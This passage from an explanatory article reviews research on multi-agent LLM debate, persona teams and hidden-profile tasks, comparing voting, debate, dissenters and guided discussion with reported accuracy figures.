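(*pA* + *pn*) / (*A* + *n*) = *p*

The expected share of right-coloured balls hasn't changed. With 6 right-coloured balls out of 10 and three answers to read, the agent might end up with 9 out of 13 (69%) if all the answers are right, or 6 out of 13 (46%) if all are wrong. The average over all possible mixes of answers, weighted by how likely each is, is still 60%. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

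In this model, discussion can make the final vote slightly less accurate. Before discussion, three agents that each have a 60% chance of being right produce a correct majority 64.8% of the time. Afterwards, the majority is correct 64.6% of the time, because the agents have all read the same answers and now tend to be right or wrong together.

The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Choi and colleagues ran teams of five agents on seven tests. With Qwen2.5-7B, a vote on the first answers averaged 76.9%, two rounds of debate 73.8% and five rounds 70.5%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the vote also scored higher (72.4% against 69.3% after two rounds), although it used far fewer answers. However, Qwen's gap comes entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six tests, voting and two rounds of debate both averaged about 73%.

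The theorem makes assumptions that may not hold in real debates. It assumes that all agents start out equally likely to be right, or at least that each agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it hears from. It also assumes that every answer counts the same, whoever gives it, and that agents respond only to answers, so a decisive argument has no more effect than a bare guess. Finally, it assumes that an agent never discovers its own mistake by thinking again.

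Real agents depart from this model. In the debates run by Ferreira and colleagues, individual agents changed from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%, so the average agent became more accurate. In a fair game, the two figures would balance. They differ probably because agents are more drawn to the majority's answer than the model assumes. When the first majority is usually right, joining it makes the average agent more accurate, but the team's answer is still the one an initial vote would have given. The theorem can therefore be roughly right about the value of debate even if it is wrong about how agents behave.

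### What personas would have to do

Choi and colleagues extend the argument to agents with different starting beliefs, and find that the group's average belief in the right answer still has no tendency to rise during discussion. Personas might improve the agents' first answers, but that would also improve a vote taken without discussion. Discussion can do better than the vote only if agents with the right answer are more persuasive, or harder to persuade, than agents with the wrong one.

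A persona stays the same from question to question, so a sceptic told to stand firm in a team discussing aspirin will defend a wrong answer as firmly as a right one. This helps the team only if the sceptic is right more often than the other agents. An instruction to check each step of the others' reasoning is more likely to help, since a sound argument should pass the check more often than a faulty one, but only if the model can tell sound arguments from faulty ones.

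Choi and colleagues tested persona teams using Qwen2.5-7B. On GSM8K, the agents were a general assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer. On MMLU's professional medicine questions, the team included a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer. Earlier researchers had used a selection method to choose these sets for similar subjects, so the personas were more likely to be useful than arbitrary ones. The table compares the results with those of the plain teams.

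| Method | GSM8K, plain | GSM8K, personas | Medicine, plain | Medicine, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, on average | 87.1% | 80.5% | 78.7% | 78.9% |
| Vote on first answers | 94.0% | 93.7% | 79.4% | 82.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 88.7% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 84.2% |
| Debate, five rounds | 83.3% | 74.3% | 80.5% | 83.8% |

The medicine results are among the most encouraging for personas. The average agent was no more accurate with a persona, yet the first vote got eight more of the 272 questions right, as one would expect if the personas had made the agents' errors less alike. Two rounds of debate added another five. These numbers are small and come from one model.

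On GSM8K, the personas lowered the average agent's accuracy by 6.7 points. Voting made up for almost all of this loss, because four other agents could outvote one that its persona had misled. In a debate, the other agents read the misled agent's faulty solution, and some apparently adopted it. Voting on the agents' first answers is therefore less risky than debate for a builder who isn't sure whether the personas help.

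Other changes to debate address the theorem's assumptions more directly. Choi and colleagues first tested one that is impossible in practice, in which any agent that finds the right answer keeps it for good. With Qwen, this raised average accuracy after five rounds from about 71% to 83%, which shows how much accuracy teams lose by abandoning right answers. They then tried rules that a real program could follow. Letting agents keep any answer that matched the majority brought the average to 75.2%, and having them adopt the majority answer 30% of the time brought it to 75.8%. Both rules move the debate closer to a vote, but neither reached the vote's 76.9%.

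*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* proposes that agents state how confident they are. If confident answers are right more often, and agents give them more weight, expected accuracy rises with each round. Since models tend to be overconfident, the researchers trained two small models to report their confidence accurately and to use the confidence other agents report. Over the six main tests, debate with the trained Qwen2.5-7B averages 75.5%, compared with 70.3% for ordinary debate and 74.3% for a vote. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures are 70.9%, 66.7% and 68.5%. The trained debaters had an advantage over the vote because they produced 25 answers per question, while the vote used five. Personas could easily undo this training, because an agent told that it is a world-famous cardiologist may sound equally sure of everything.

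A team can also break the symmetry between agents by giving one of them more control. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), a leader keeps its own line of reasoning and the other agents only send it criticisms. The paper proves that this improves the expected result under certain assumptions about how the leader uses the criticism. Unequal influence helps only when it favours the agent that is right, so a leader can also lower accuracy, as it did in the hierarchical teams of Muralidharan and colleagues. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, debates in which a central agent combined the answers did worst, averaging 65.5% for Qwen after two rounds.

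### The order in which agents speak

Some of that influence comes from an agent's place in the prompt. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the order in which agents' answers appear, which they call role allocation. Their agents had no personas, so any effect came from position.

Ten agents answered a question, read one another's answers and revised once. When the researchers changed only the order of those answers, putting the right ones last, accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B rose from 70.4% to 81.8% on a set of logic puzzles and from 64.8% to 76.0% on a set of geometry questions. In a smaller experiment on three questions, the prompt began with 40 right answers, and about 20 wrong ones placed after them were enough to change the outcome half the time.

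Putting the right answers last requires knowing them, so Zhang and colleagues also tried ending with the answer most agents agreed on. This helped much less, raising Qwen's scores to 72.0% and 68.4%. Across nine models, ending with the majority answer usually improved on ordinary debate, but it didn't always beat a vote. With GPT-4o mini it scored 89.2% on the logic puzzles against 82.4% for voting, and with a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 it scored 85.2% against 86.8%.

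Fixed and random orders gave similar accuracy in these experiments, because without personas the right answer is equally likely to come from any agent. That may not hold for a persona team. If the program always lists the sceptic last, the sceptic's answer will carry extra weight on every question, and the team will be more or less accurate depending on how accurate the sceptic is. An experimenter who doesn't shuffle the order could easily mistake this effect of order for an effect of the persona.

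## Judgement and open-ended work, where several views may count

Suppose the aspirin team has finished checking the article and now has to choose between two rewritten versions. Version A covers more of the evidence, and version B is easier to read. The agents have the same information and agree on the scores. They give A 9 out of 10 for completeness and 5 for clarity, and B 5 for completeness and 8 for clarity. If the cardiologist gives completeness 70% of the weight and clarity 30%, A wins by 7.8 to 5.9. If another agent, with the persona of a patient, reverses the weights, B wins by 7.1 to 6.2.

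The best argument for using personas in tasks that call for judgement is that a persona can change what an agent prioritises, which sometimes decides the answer. A persona can't supply a missing fact, however, and it is harder in these tasks to tell which agent made a mistake.

### What could count as an error

Researchers usually get round this difficulty by using people's judgements as the standard.

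| Task | Standard | What counts as an error | Weakness of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading two answers | The majority verdict of human graders | Choosing a different winner | The graders often disagree |
| Judging which stories are alike | A label based on human judgements | Choosing the other story | Another reading may be just as defensible |
| Coding transcripts | Labels that trained coders agreed on, using written definitions | Adding a label the coders left out, or missing one they used | The definitions may be ambiguous |
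| Producing ideas | Human ratings of novelty and usefulness | Only an irrelevant or unworkable idea is plainly wrong | The better idea depends on how much novelty is worth |

For the first three tasks, "accuracy" means agreement with people, so a persona that leads an agent to a reasonable but unusual judgement will lower accuracy.

### Early evidence from grading

An early result in favour of personas comes from grading. In *ChatEval*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) had pairs of ChatGPT agents compare two chatbots' answers to 80 open-ended questions, such as how to deal with stress. The agents spoke in turn for two rounds. To test whether the personas mattered, the researchers replaced them all with the same description of an annotator and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. Kappa, in the last column, measures agreement with the human majority beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

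| Graders | Agreement with human majority | Questions out of 80 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.8% | 43 | 0.27 |
| Two agents, same description | 53.8% | 43 | 0.25 |
| Two agents, different personas | 60.0% | 48 | 0.33 |

Agents with different personas beat agents with the same description by only five questions, although Chan and colleagues concluded that different personas are essential. Other changes to the procedure moved the score almost as much. Agreement was 60.0% when three agents with personas spoke in turn and 55.0% when they spoke simultaneously. The paper gives two figures, 60.0% and 62.5%, for what seems to be the same three-agent team speaking in turn. With GPT-4, the team with personas beat a single agent by two questions. The researchers report results for agents with the same description only for ChatGPT.

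The same-description team was also a weak baseline because the researchers set the temperature to 0. At that setting, a model almost always chooses its most likely words, so two agents with the same description were likely to respond similarly. Personas were therefore the main source of variety. Sampling at a higher temperature might have produced as much variety, but the experiment didn't test this.

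The three human graders agreed with the majority 71.7% of the time on average, much more often than any of the agent teams, but this comparison favours the humans because each grader's own vote helped to make the majority. Combining graders' votes can also favour the models. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which tested model judges on summaries of code and descriptions of code changes, found that when human raters disagree, pooling their labels often makes the models appear to match or surpass people. A persona team that scores well against a majority label may therefore still do poorly on cases where people disagree.

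### How less accurate voters can make a better panel

Stories leave more room for interpretation than chatbot answers do. In a 2026 competition task, systems had to decide which of two stories was more like a third. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry with a panel of 31 personas, each run on three open models with 14 to 27 billion parameters. Each persona answered independently, and a majority vote decided the panel's answer.

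The personas fell into two groups, which the researchers compared on 200 development questions. The 18 "practitioners" each had a profession or a method of analysis, and included a literary critic, a psychoanalyst, a postcolonial critic and a fact-checker. The 13 "lay people" included a taxi driver, a nurse, a retiree and a sixteenth-century pirate.

| | Practitioners | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
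| Average accuracy of one persona | 71.0% | 71.7% |
| Error correlation between two personas | 0.388 | 0.461 |
| Questions two personas both got wrong | 16.4% | 17.3% |
| Accuracy of the family's majority vote | 76.0% | 75.3% |

The practitioners were slightly worse individually but slightly better as a panel. This can happen when their mistakes overlap less. Suppose three lay voters are all wrong on the same three questions out of ten, so each scores 70% and so does their vote. Three practitioners are each wrong on four questions. The first is wrong on 1 to 4, the second on 4 to 7, and the third on 7 to 10. Each scores 60%, but a majority is wrong only on questions 4 and 7, so their vote scores 80%. By the formula for the effective number of voters, thirteen practitioners with the measured correlation are equivalent to about 2.3 independent voters, and thirteen lay people to about 2.0.

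The mechanism is sound, but the practitioners' advantage was tiny, at 0.7 points, or one or two questions out of 200. With random panels of 13 practitioners, to match the number of lay people, the practitioners' average fell to 75.8%. On one of the three models, Gemma 3 27B, the lay panel did better (74.5% against 74.1%). Both panels used personas, so the comparison doesn't show whether either would beat the same number of answers from a plain prompt.

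In a study by Upravitelev and colleagues, the apparent gain from selecting the best personas almost entirely disappeared on new questions. They searched for the best panel of eight and found one that scored 82.0% on the development questions. On 400 new questions it scored 70.5%, one question better than the full panel's majority vote, which scored 70.25%.

### More disagreement without better labels

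Agents that only vote cannot question one another's priorities. Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, let them do so in qualitative coding, which means labelling passages in interviews or other transcripts according to a written codebook. Two agents labelled 579 passages from online mathematics lessons, using eight codes such as "encouragement" and "guiding feedback". If they disagreed, they discussed the passage, and if they still disagreed, a neutral third agent decided.

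Each of the two agents had a bold, empathetic or balanced persona, which gave three matched pairs and three mixed ones. The researchers tested every pair at three temperatures on six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. In four of the models, mixed pairs were less likely to agree immediately and more likely to agree only after discussion. The effect was strongest in Llama 3.2 3B, where mixing personas roughly halved the odds of immediate agreement. But mixing personas did not significantly change how often the final labels matched those of the human coders in any of the six models.

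Discussion usually did not help. Borchers and colleagues made 432 comparisons between a team and a single agent, one for each combination of model, code, temperature and type of pair. Of the 70 significant differences, 65 favoured the single agent and 5 favoured the team. All 5 came from one model, OpenHermes V2 7B, and one code, guiding feedback.

Two of the researchers read 150 of the conversations in which that model's labels had improved. The agents gave reasons in only about 80 of 900 turns, even though the prompt had asked for them, and some discussed remarks that weren't in the passage. According to the theory of human teams, disagreement helps when members work through one another's reasons, which these agents rarely gave.

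The accuracy measure may have hidden some effects. Most codes were rare. On average, the human coders applied each code to about 7.6% of passages. If all eight codes count equally, a program that never applied any of them would match the human coders on about 92% of decisions, more than the best team's 90.0%. A persona that helped agents notice rare codes might therefore barely change overall accuracy, or even lower it by adding false alarms. The codebook was also unusually clear, because earlier researchers had refined it. Personas might matter more with a rough first draft, where the agents would have to work out what each code should mean.

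### New ideas, useful ideas and varied ideas

In human teams, diversity correlates slightly more with performance on creative work than on other work, which is some reason to expect personas to help more here. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked human and AI teams for ideas on six problems, from plastic waste to an imaginary pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". Five human judges rated the ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing whether people or models had produced them. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and scored each idea's creativity as its novelty multiplied by its usefulness.

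The study tested the effect of personas only with GPT-4.1. Some teams had no personas, some had one persona shared by every agent, and some had a different persona for each agent. The persona descriptions came from real participants in the study and emphasised creative thinking.

| Team | Novelty | Usefulness | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personas | 0.541 | 0.534 | 0.269 |
| Same persona | 0.461 | 0.587 | 0.258 |
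| Different personas | 0.480 | 0.585 | 0.267 |

Overall creativity did not differ significantly between the three kinds of team. Each group had nearly 500 ideas, so the test would probably have detected a large difference. But personas made the ideas clearly less novel and more useful. Hu, Jiang and colleagues suggest that personas steer agents towards realistic solutions that suit the character, though they did not test this explanation.

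Almost all of this shift came from giving agents a persona, whether shared or different. Teams with different personas scored only 0.019 higher on novelty and 0.002 lower on usefulness than teams with a shared one. Whether the shift is an improvement depends on the job. It might suit a charity that needs a plan it can carry out next month better than a company looking for an unusual product.

How GPT-4.1 teams worked together had a much larger effect. Teams that chose the best of their initial ideas scored 0.212 for creativity, while teams that repeatedly proposed and rated new ones scored 0.308. With o3 at its high reasoning setting, the scores were 0.322 and 0.343, so discussion seems to add less when a model already reasons at length. The researchers didn't compare o3 teams with and without personas, so it's unclear whether the shift towards useful ideas also occurs in reasoning models.

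A builder may want a range of ideas instead of one good one. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this range in research proposals on 20 topics in AI. For each topic, 50 separate teams of three agents running on DeepSeek-V3 wrote one proposal each. The researchers scored the resulting set with the Vendi score:

exp(−Σ *λ* log *λ*)

The values *λ* are calculated from a table of the similarity between every pair of proposals, and each is the share of the variation that lies in one independent direction. Like *K*\*, which measures variety in agents' written answers, the score is roughly a count of distinct texts. For example, two proposals with a similarity of 0.8 count as about 1.4 distinct texts.

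In one experiment, every agent in a team played either a senior researcher or a first-year PhD student. Each team communicated in one of two ways. Agents either spoke in turn and saw the whole conversation, or wrote alone before a group discussion, a technique intended to protect independent ideas in human groups.

| Persona of all three agents | Open conversation | Writing alone first | Difference |
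|---|---|---|---|
| Senior researcher | 3.125 | 2.669 | −0.456 |
| First-year PhD student | 2.236 | 2.196 | −0.040 |

The communication structure mattered for teams of senior researchers on all 20 topics, but had no significant effect for teams of students. Surprisingly, the senior teams' proposals were less varied when the agents wrote alone first. A discussion method that works with one set of personas may not work the same way with another.

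It is less clear which persona produces more variety. When Chen and colleagues pooled the proposals from all topics, student teams scored 8.08 and teams of senior researchers 5.57, the reverse of the order in the table. The pooled score also counts differences between topics, but someone who wants many ideas about one problem needs variety within a topic. The paper's figures for that conflict too. One comparison implies a score of about 1.66 for senior teams in ordinary discussion, and another gives 3.09.

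Those teams each used one persona throughout, so they don't test persona diversity. A team of experts from different fields comes closer to doing so, and it had the lowest pooled score, 4.65. Each expert may well have contributed something different, but an editor agent then merged the discussion into a single proposal, and these proposals were similar across teams. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) warns that an apparent effect of diversity may come from the way a system combines its agents' work.

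Mixing models increased variety more than mixing experts did. Student teams combining DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.40 for variety within topics, compared with 2.75 when all three agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.

### Representing more views and giving a more reliable verdict

People often claim that a panel of personas represents more points of view and that its verdict is more reliable, but these are separate claims. Suppose six out of ten readers think one story is the closer match and four choose the other. A panel that votes six to four for the majority's choice and a panel that votes ten to nothing for it are equally accurate by the majority standard, but only the six-to-four panel represents the readers' disagreement. Comparing the verdict with some standard therefore tests reliability but not representation, which requires comparing the panel's spread of answers and reasons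 with those of real people.

The story experiment shows how the two aims can conflict. The feminist literary critic had the lowest accuracy of the 31 personas, averaging 63.6% over the three models. Other practitioners were right 42.0% of the time when they mentioned "gender roles" in their answers and 66.2% when they didn't, though the stories that prompted such remarks may have been harder. Upravitelev and colleagues suggest that attention to gender may have distracted the agents from what makes the stories similar, or led them to valid readings that the answer key left out. Removing the feminist critic would make the panel more reliable if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, it would raise the score by removing a legitimate view.

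The personas also disagreed less than people did. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, the human annotators scored 0.33. The 31 personas scored 0.73 on Qwen3-14B and 0.72 on Gemma 3 27B, so most of them gave the same judgements, which is consistent with research on persona collapse. Agreement fell to 0.42 when the researchers treated every combination of persona and model as a separate annotator. Part of the gap is an artefact, because the researchers kept only the most common of each persona's ten answers, which removes random variation. But matching the amount of human disagreement wouldn't be enough, since agents can also disagree because of careless mistakes that no thoughtful reader would make.

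If a builder wants to collect different views, a majority vote is the wrong last step, because it discards the minority's answer and reasons. It would be better to show a person the competing judgements and the reasons for each. In the coding experiment, agents occasionally proposed a new category or an additional code for a passage. These proposals earned no credit in the scoring, but a researcher revising the codebook might find them useful.

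Disagreement can also help identify which verdicts need checking. In the story experiment, the agents were much more likely to be correct on questions they answered consistently, with a correlation of 0.61 across questions. The researchers measured consistency by asking each persona the same question ten times, so a builder may be able to get much of the same benefit by repeatedly sampling a prompt without a persona.

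## Whether different agents bring out facts and expertise the others lack

In nearly all the experiments so far, every agent on a team read the same material. According to the categorization-elaboration model, teams should do better when their members know different things and share what they know. Psychologists test this with a task called a hidden profile. The facts that everyone has favour a wrong option, and the right one becomes clear only when members pool the facts that each holds alone. Voting can't solve the task because almost every member starts with the wrong answer.

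### Hidden profiles in human groups

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate was described by sixteen items. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C had four of each, and the remaining items were neutral. In some groups, every member read all the items. In the others, each member's sheet left some out, but the four sheets together included them all. The table shows how one version of the incomplete sheets made A look worse than B.

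| Candidate | On one member's sheet | On all four sheets together |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 good points, 4 bad | 8 good points, 4 bad |
| B | 4 good points, 1 bad | 4 good points, 4 bad |

Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with scattered facts. Discussion didn't correct the first impression. In the version shown in the table, support for A fell from 25% of members before they talked to 20% afterwards, while support for B rose from 61% to 75%. After discussion, members of the groups with scattered facts also remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all known from the start.

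Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. A fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, the chance that it comes up rises from 30% when one person knows it to 76% when all four do. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which in this study was usually the wrong one.

Later research found the same failure in many settings. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 hidden-profile studies and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were scattered among members than when every member had them all, as reported in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much of the unshared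 information it discussed.

Agents communicate in text and have no obvious reason to keep facts to themselves, so it matters whether typing or differing interests keep people in groups from sharing what they know. *Zoom and its Discontents*, citing the same meta-analysis, reports that groups communicating by computer shared unique facts and made decisions as well as groups meeting in person. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, the researchers gave members the same preferences and paid them for good decisions, but the groups still chose the worse option most of the time.

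Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help. In a second version of their scattered condition, half of each group read sheets that favoured B and the other half read sheets that favoured C. These groups chose A even less often than groups whose sheets all favoured B (12% against 24%), though the difference was not significant. All seven groups that chose A happened to have at least two members who preferred it from the start.

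A larger experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues in 2006 did find a benefit. In it, 135 groups of three chose among four job applicants. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best applicant. Groups whose members began with different favourites found it more often, even when nobody's favourite was right, largely because they discussed the facts more intensively. These members really held the views they argued for, whereas an agent with a sceptic persona disagrees because it was prompted to.

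People often fail to solve a problem even after hearing all the facts. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants some of the facts about a hiring decision, then a record of a discussion that included all of them. The participants still hardly ever solved the problem. In *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) therefore treat discussing facts and processing them as separate steps, each of which can be too shallow or too one-sided. A team of agents could fail at either step, and each failure would need a different remedy.

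### An evacuation with scattered facts

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles for language models. In one of them, four agents lead a village threatened by a flood and must choose where to evacuate. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels are ready with supplies, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school with little privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it. Each agent also has one more fact.

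| Agent | Fact that only this agent has | What it shows when combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge | With agent 2's fact: the bridge is about to flood |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute | With agent 1's fact: the bridge is about to flood |
| 3 | The supply truck was heading for the tunnel | With agent 4's fact: the tunnel is blocked |
| 4 | A massive fire has blocked the supply truck | With agent 3's fact: the tunnel is blocked |

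The right answer is North Hill, which villagers can still reach by the driveway. No agent can work this out alone. Agent 4 knows that a fire has stopped the truck but doesn't know where the truck is, so the fact seems barely relevant to the choice. The team succeeds only if agents mention facts whose importance they can't yet see.

Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks and adapted five from human studies. GPT-4.1 generated the other 57. The researchers kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only their own share. A team's score is the percentage of its agents that give the right answer after discussion.

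Across 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, teams with the facts scattered among their agents averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 67.1% in a team and 98.1% alone. Models that did well alone didn't always do well in a team. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower in a team than alone with all the facts, and discussion didn't help GPT-5 Nano at all.

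The researchers also gave the three tasks they had written to 24 groups of four people, who chatted online for 15 minutes.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at drawing the right conclusion from all the facts, but worse at pooling them. Part of this difficulty may come from the set-up. Stasser and Titus warned their participants that others might have different information, but Li and colleagues did not warn the agents. The prompt also asked for only one or two sentences per turn, which discourages an agent from listing everything it knows.

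Adding agents made the problem worse. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's score by 34.8 points in teams of three but only 0.6 points in teams of seven. The larger teams also had more facts to put together, and the researchers had only five tasks for each size above four, so the exact trend is uncertain. More rounds of discussion didn't reliably help either, as the score peaked at 15 rounds and was lower at 20.

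### Telling agents to disagree

Li and colleagues tested whether quarrelsome personas would stop GPT-4.1 agents from settling on the obvious answer too soon. They used the three tasks they had written and changed the instructions for all four agents at once.

| Instruction | Agents with the right answer | Teams with a right majority |
|---|---|---|
| Very cooperative | 24.2% | 23.3% |
| Constructive | 20.0% | 16.7% |
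| Conflictual | 1.7% | 0% |
| Very conflictual | 25.8% | 0% |
| Others may have different information | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Share all your information | 46.7% | 46.7% |

The highly conflictual agents answered correctly about as often as the cooperative ones, but no team had a majority for the right answer. Both instructions about information worked better than any instruction about the agents' manner.

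In a separate experiment, the researchers told only some of the four agents to dissent. The table shows the share of agents that answered correctly.

| Model | No dissenters | One | Two | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.3% | 49.2% | 34.2% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.3% | 36.1% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 27.8% | 36.1% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 30.6% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

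One dissenter more than doubled GPT-4.1's score and cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's by almost two thirds. If the dissenter had always been wrong and the other three agents had answered as before, Gemini 2.5 Flash would still have scored about 67%, so the dissenter must also have made its teammates less accurate. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored highest with three dissenters (77.8%, against 66.7% with none).

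Li and colleagues suggest that a little opposition helps teams that agree too early and disrupts teams that already share information well. This fits the results for GPT-5 mini, which never found the right answer without a dissenter. With so few tasks, the figures are a poor guide to how many dissenters a given model needs, but they are better evidence that a builder can't assume a sceptic that helped one model will help another.

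Human groups show a similar mix of benefits and drawbacks. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that used a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion but also had more personal conflict. The paper cautions that the benefit may shrink when the shared facts are more misleading.

### Missing facts or faulty reasoning

To find out which step fails, Li and colleagues changed how facts entered the discussion on 18 of the tasks. In one condition, every agent's first message automatically included all its information. In another, a "secretary" agent with no facts of its own summarised after each round what the others had disclosed so far.

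They also designed a short procedure that doesn't tell agents that their information differs. In each of two rounds, every agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain, and votes.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
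| Secretary's summaries | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange facts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| All facts in the first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The model, the tasks and the team's combined facts stayed the same, and the agents almost always reached the right answer when the facts appeared in the conversation. Their difficulty in ordinary discussion, especially for GPT-4.1, is therefore getting the facts into the conversation. It can't be an inability to combine them, which might explain the failures of the people in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiments.

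The secretary's results complicate this for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Summaries of what agents had already said raised its score by 54 points, so in many of its failed discussions the agents had probably shared the decisive facts but overlooked them. The summaries may also have helped agents notice missing facts and supply them. Forced disclosure is similarly ambiguous, because agents share all the facts before anyone argues for an option. It shows that agents can use facts they receive early, but they might give the same facts less weight once the team has settled on a favourite.

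The starting scores in this experiment also look too low. GPT-4.1 averaged 32.1% on the 58 four-agent tasks elsewhere in the study but only 3.7% on these 18, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on the full benchmark but 17.3% here. Such large drops are unlikely to be due to chance, since the researchers picked 15 of the 18 tasks at random. They may have run or scored the ordinary discussions differently. The rise to 80.0% with the exchange procedure is still large when measured from 32.1%.

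The transcripts fit this account. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the main comparison, said when a fact was new to them ("Your point about the dam is new to me") and asked for missing facts. Agents running on weaker models tended to agree and propose a vote before they had shared the hidden facts.

### Newer models and guided discussion

The newest models in HiddenBench date from 2025, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar test of more recent Claude models. Groups of four agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring or buying property, and the decisive facts were split among the agents. In 400 runs per model, a majority chose correctly about 85% of the time in groups running on Mythos 5. In groups running on the other models, this happened only 17% to 36% of the time, although single agents with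 all the facts were right nearly every time. The failure is therefore much smaller in at least one very capable model, but other recent models still show it.

Anthropic also tested for the opposite weakness, believing too readily. One agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could catch the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

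In one of these two tests, an agent has to doubt a lone liar, and in the other it has to believe a lone teammate who has a decisive fact. Anthropic argues that turning "a simple dial" towards scepticism or trust would therefore fix one failure and worsen the other. A sceptic persona is much like such a dial, because it applies to every message the agent reads, regardless of who wrote it or what evidence it contains.

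Anthropic reports no experiment that tests this argument by making the same agents more sceptical or more open and measuring both failures. The collapse of Gemini 2.5 Flash with one dissenter is consistent with the argument, but Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so the two abilities can improve together.

A builder can also leave the agents as they are and manage the conversation. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, wrote a program that does this without knowing any of the private facts. After each message, the agents report how likely they think each option is. The program uses these reports and the transcript to estimate how much the agents disagree, whether they are repeating themselves, and whether they have become confident without new evidence. It then makes one of four requests:

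- challenge the leading answer
- explain a disagreement
- give a new fact that bears on the decision
- speak up briefly with useful facts, if the agent has said little so far

The first two requests go to the agent whose view differs most from the group's average, and the other two go to the agent that has spoken least.

On HiddenBench, teams using ordinary discussion averaged 28.5% across 15 models, most of them open models from 2024 and 2025. Single agents with all the facts averaged 73.1%, and teams guided by a simple set of fixed rules averaged 84.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a better model from 2026, was still poor at pooling facts in ordinary discussion, where its teams scored 43.1%. It scored 95.4% as a single agent with all the facts and 100% in teams guided by the rules.

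Babu and colleagues then removed each request in turn. Accuracy fell most without the request that draws out quiet agents, and fell substantially without the request for new facts. Removing the challenge made only a modest difference, and removing the request to explain a disagreement made the least. A sceptic persona mainly supplies challenges, so if facts are missing, a builder may gain more from having the program ask each agent what it knows than from adding a sceptic.

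### When one member knows the most

Sometimes one member of a team has most of the useful knowledge. Pappu and colleagues tested whether teams use that member's knowledge. In two of their tasks, a team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon or a fire at sea. In a third, it ranks candidates for student body president, as in Stasser and Titus's experiment. One agent received expert information about the items or candidates, and the team discussed for four rounds.

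The score measures error, so lower is better. Placing an item third when it belongs first adds two points. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku or a mixture of the two. Both are small models from 2024.

| Task | Expert alone | Team of four experts | One expert, not named | One expert, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 16.2 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Sea | 21.4 | 19.1 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
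| President | 2.6 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

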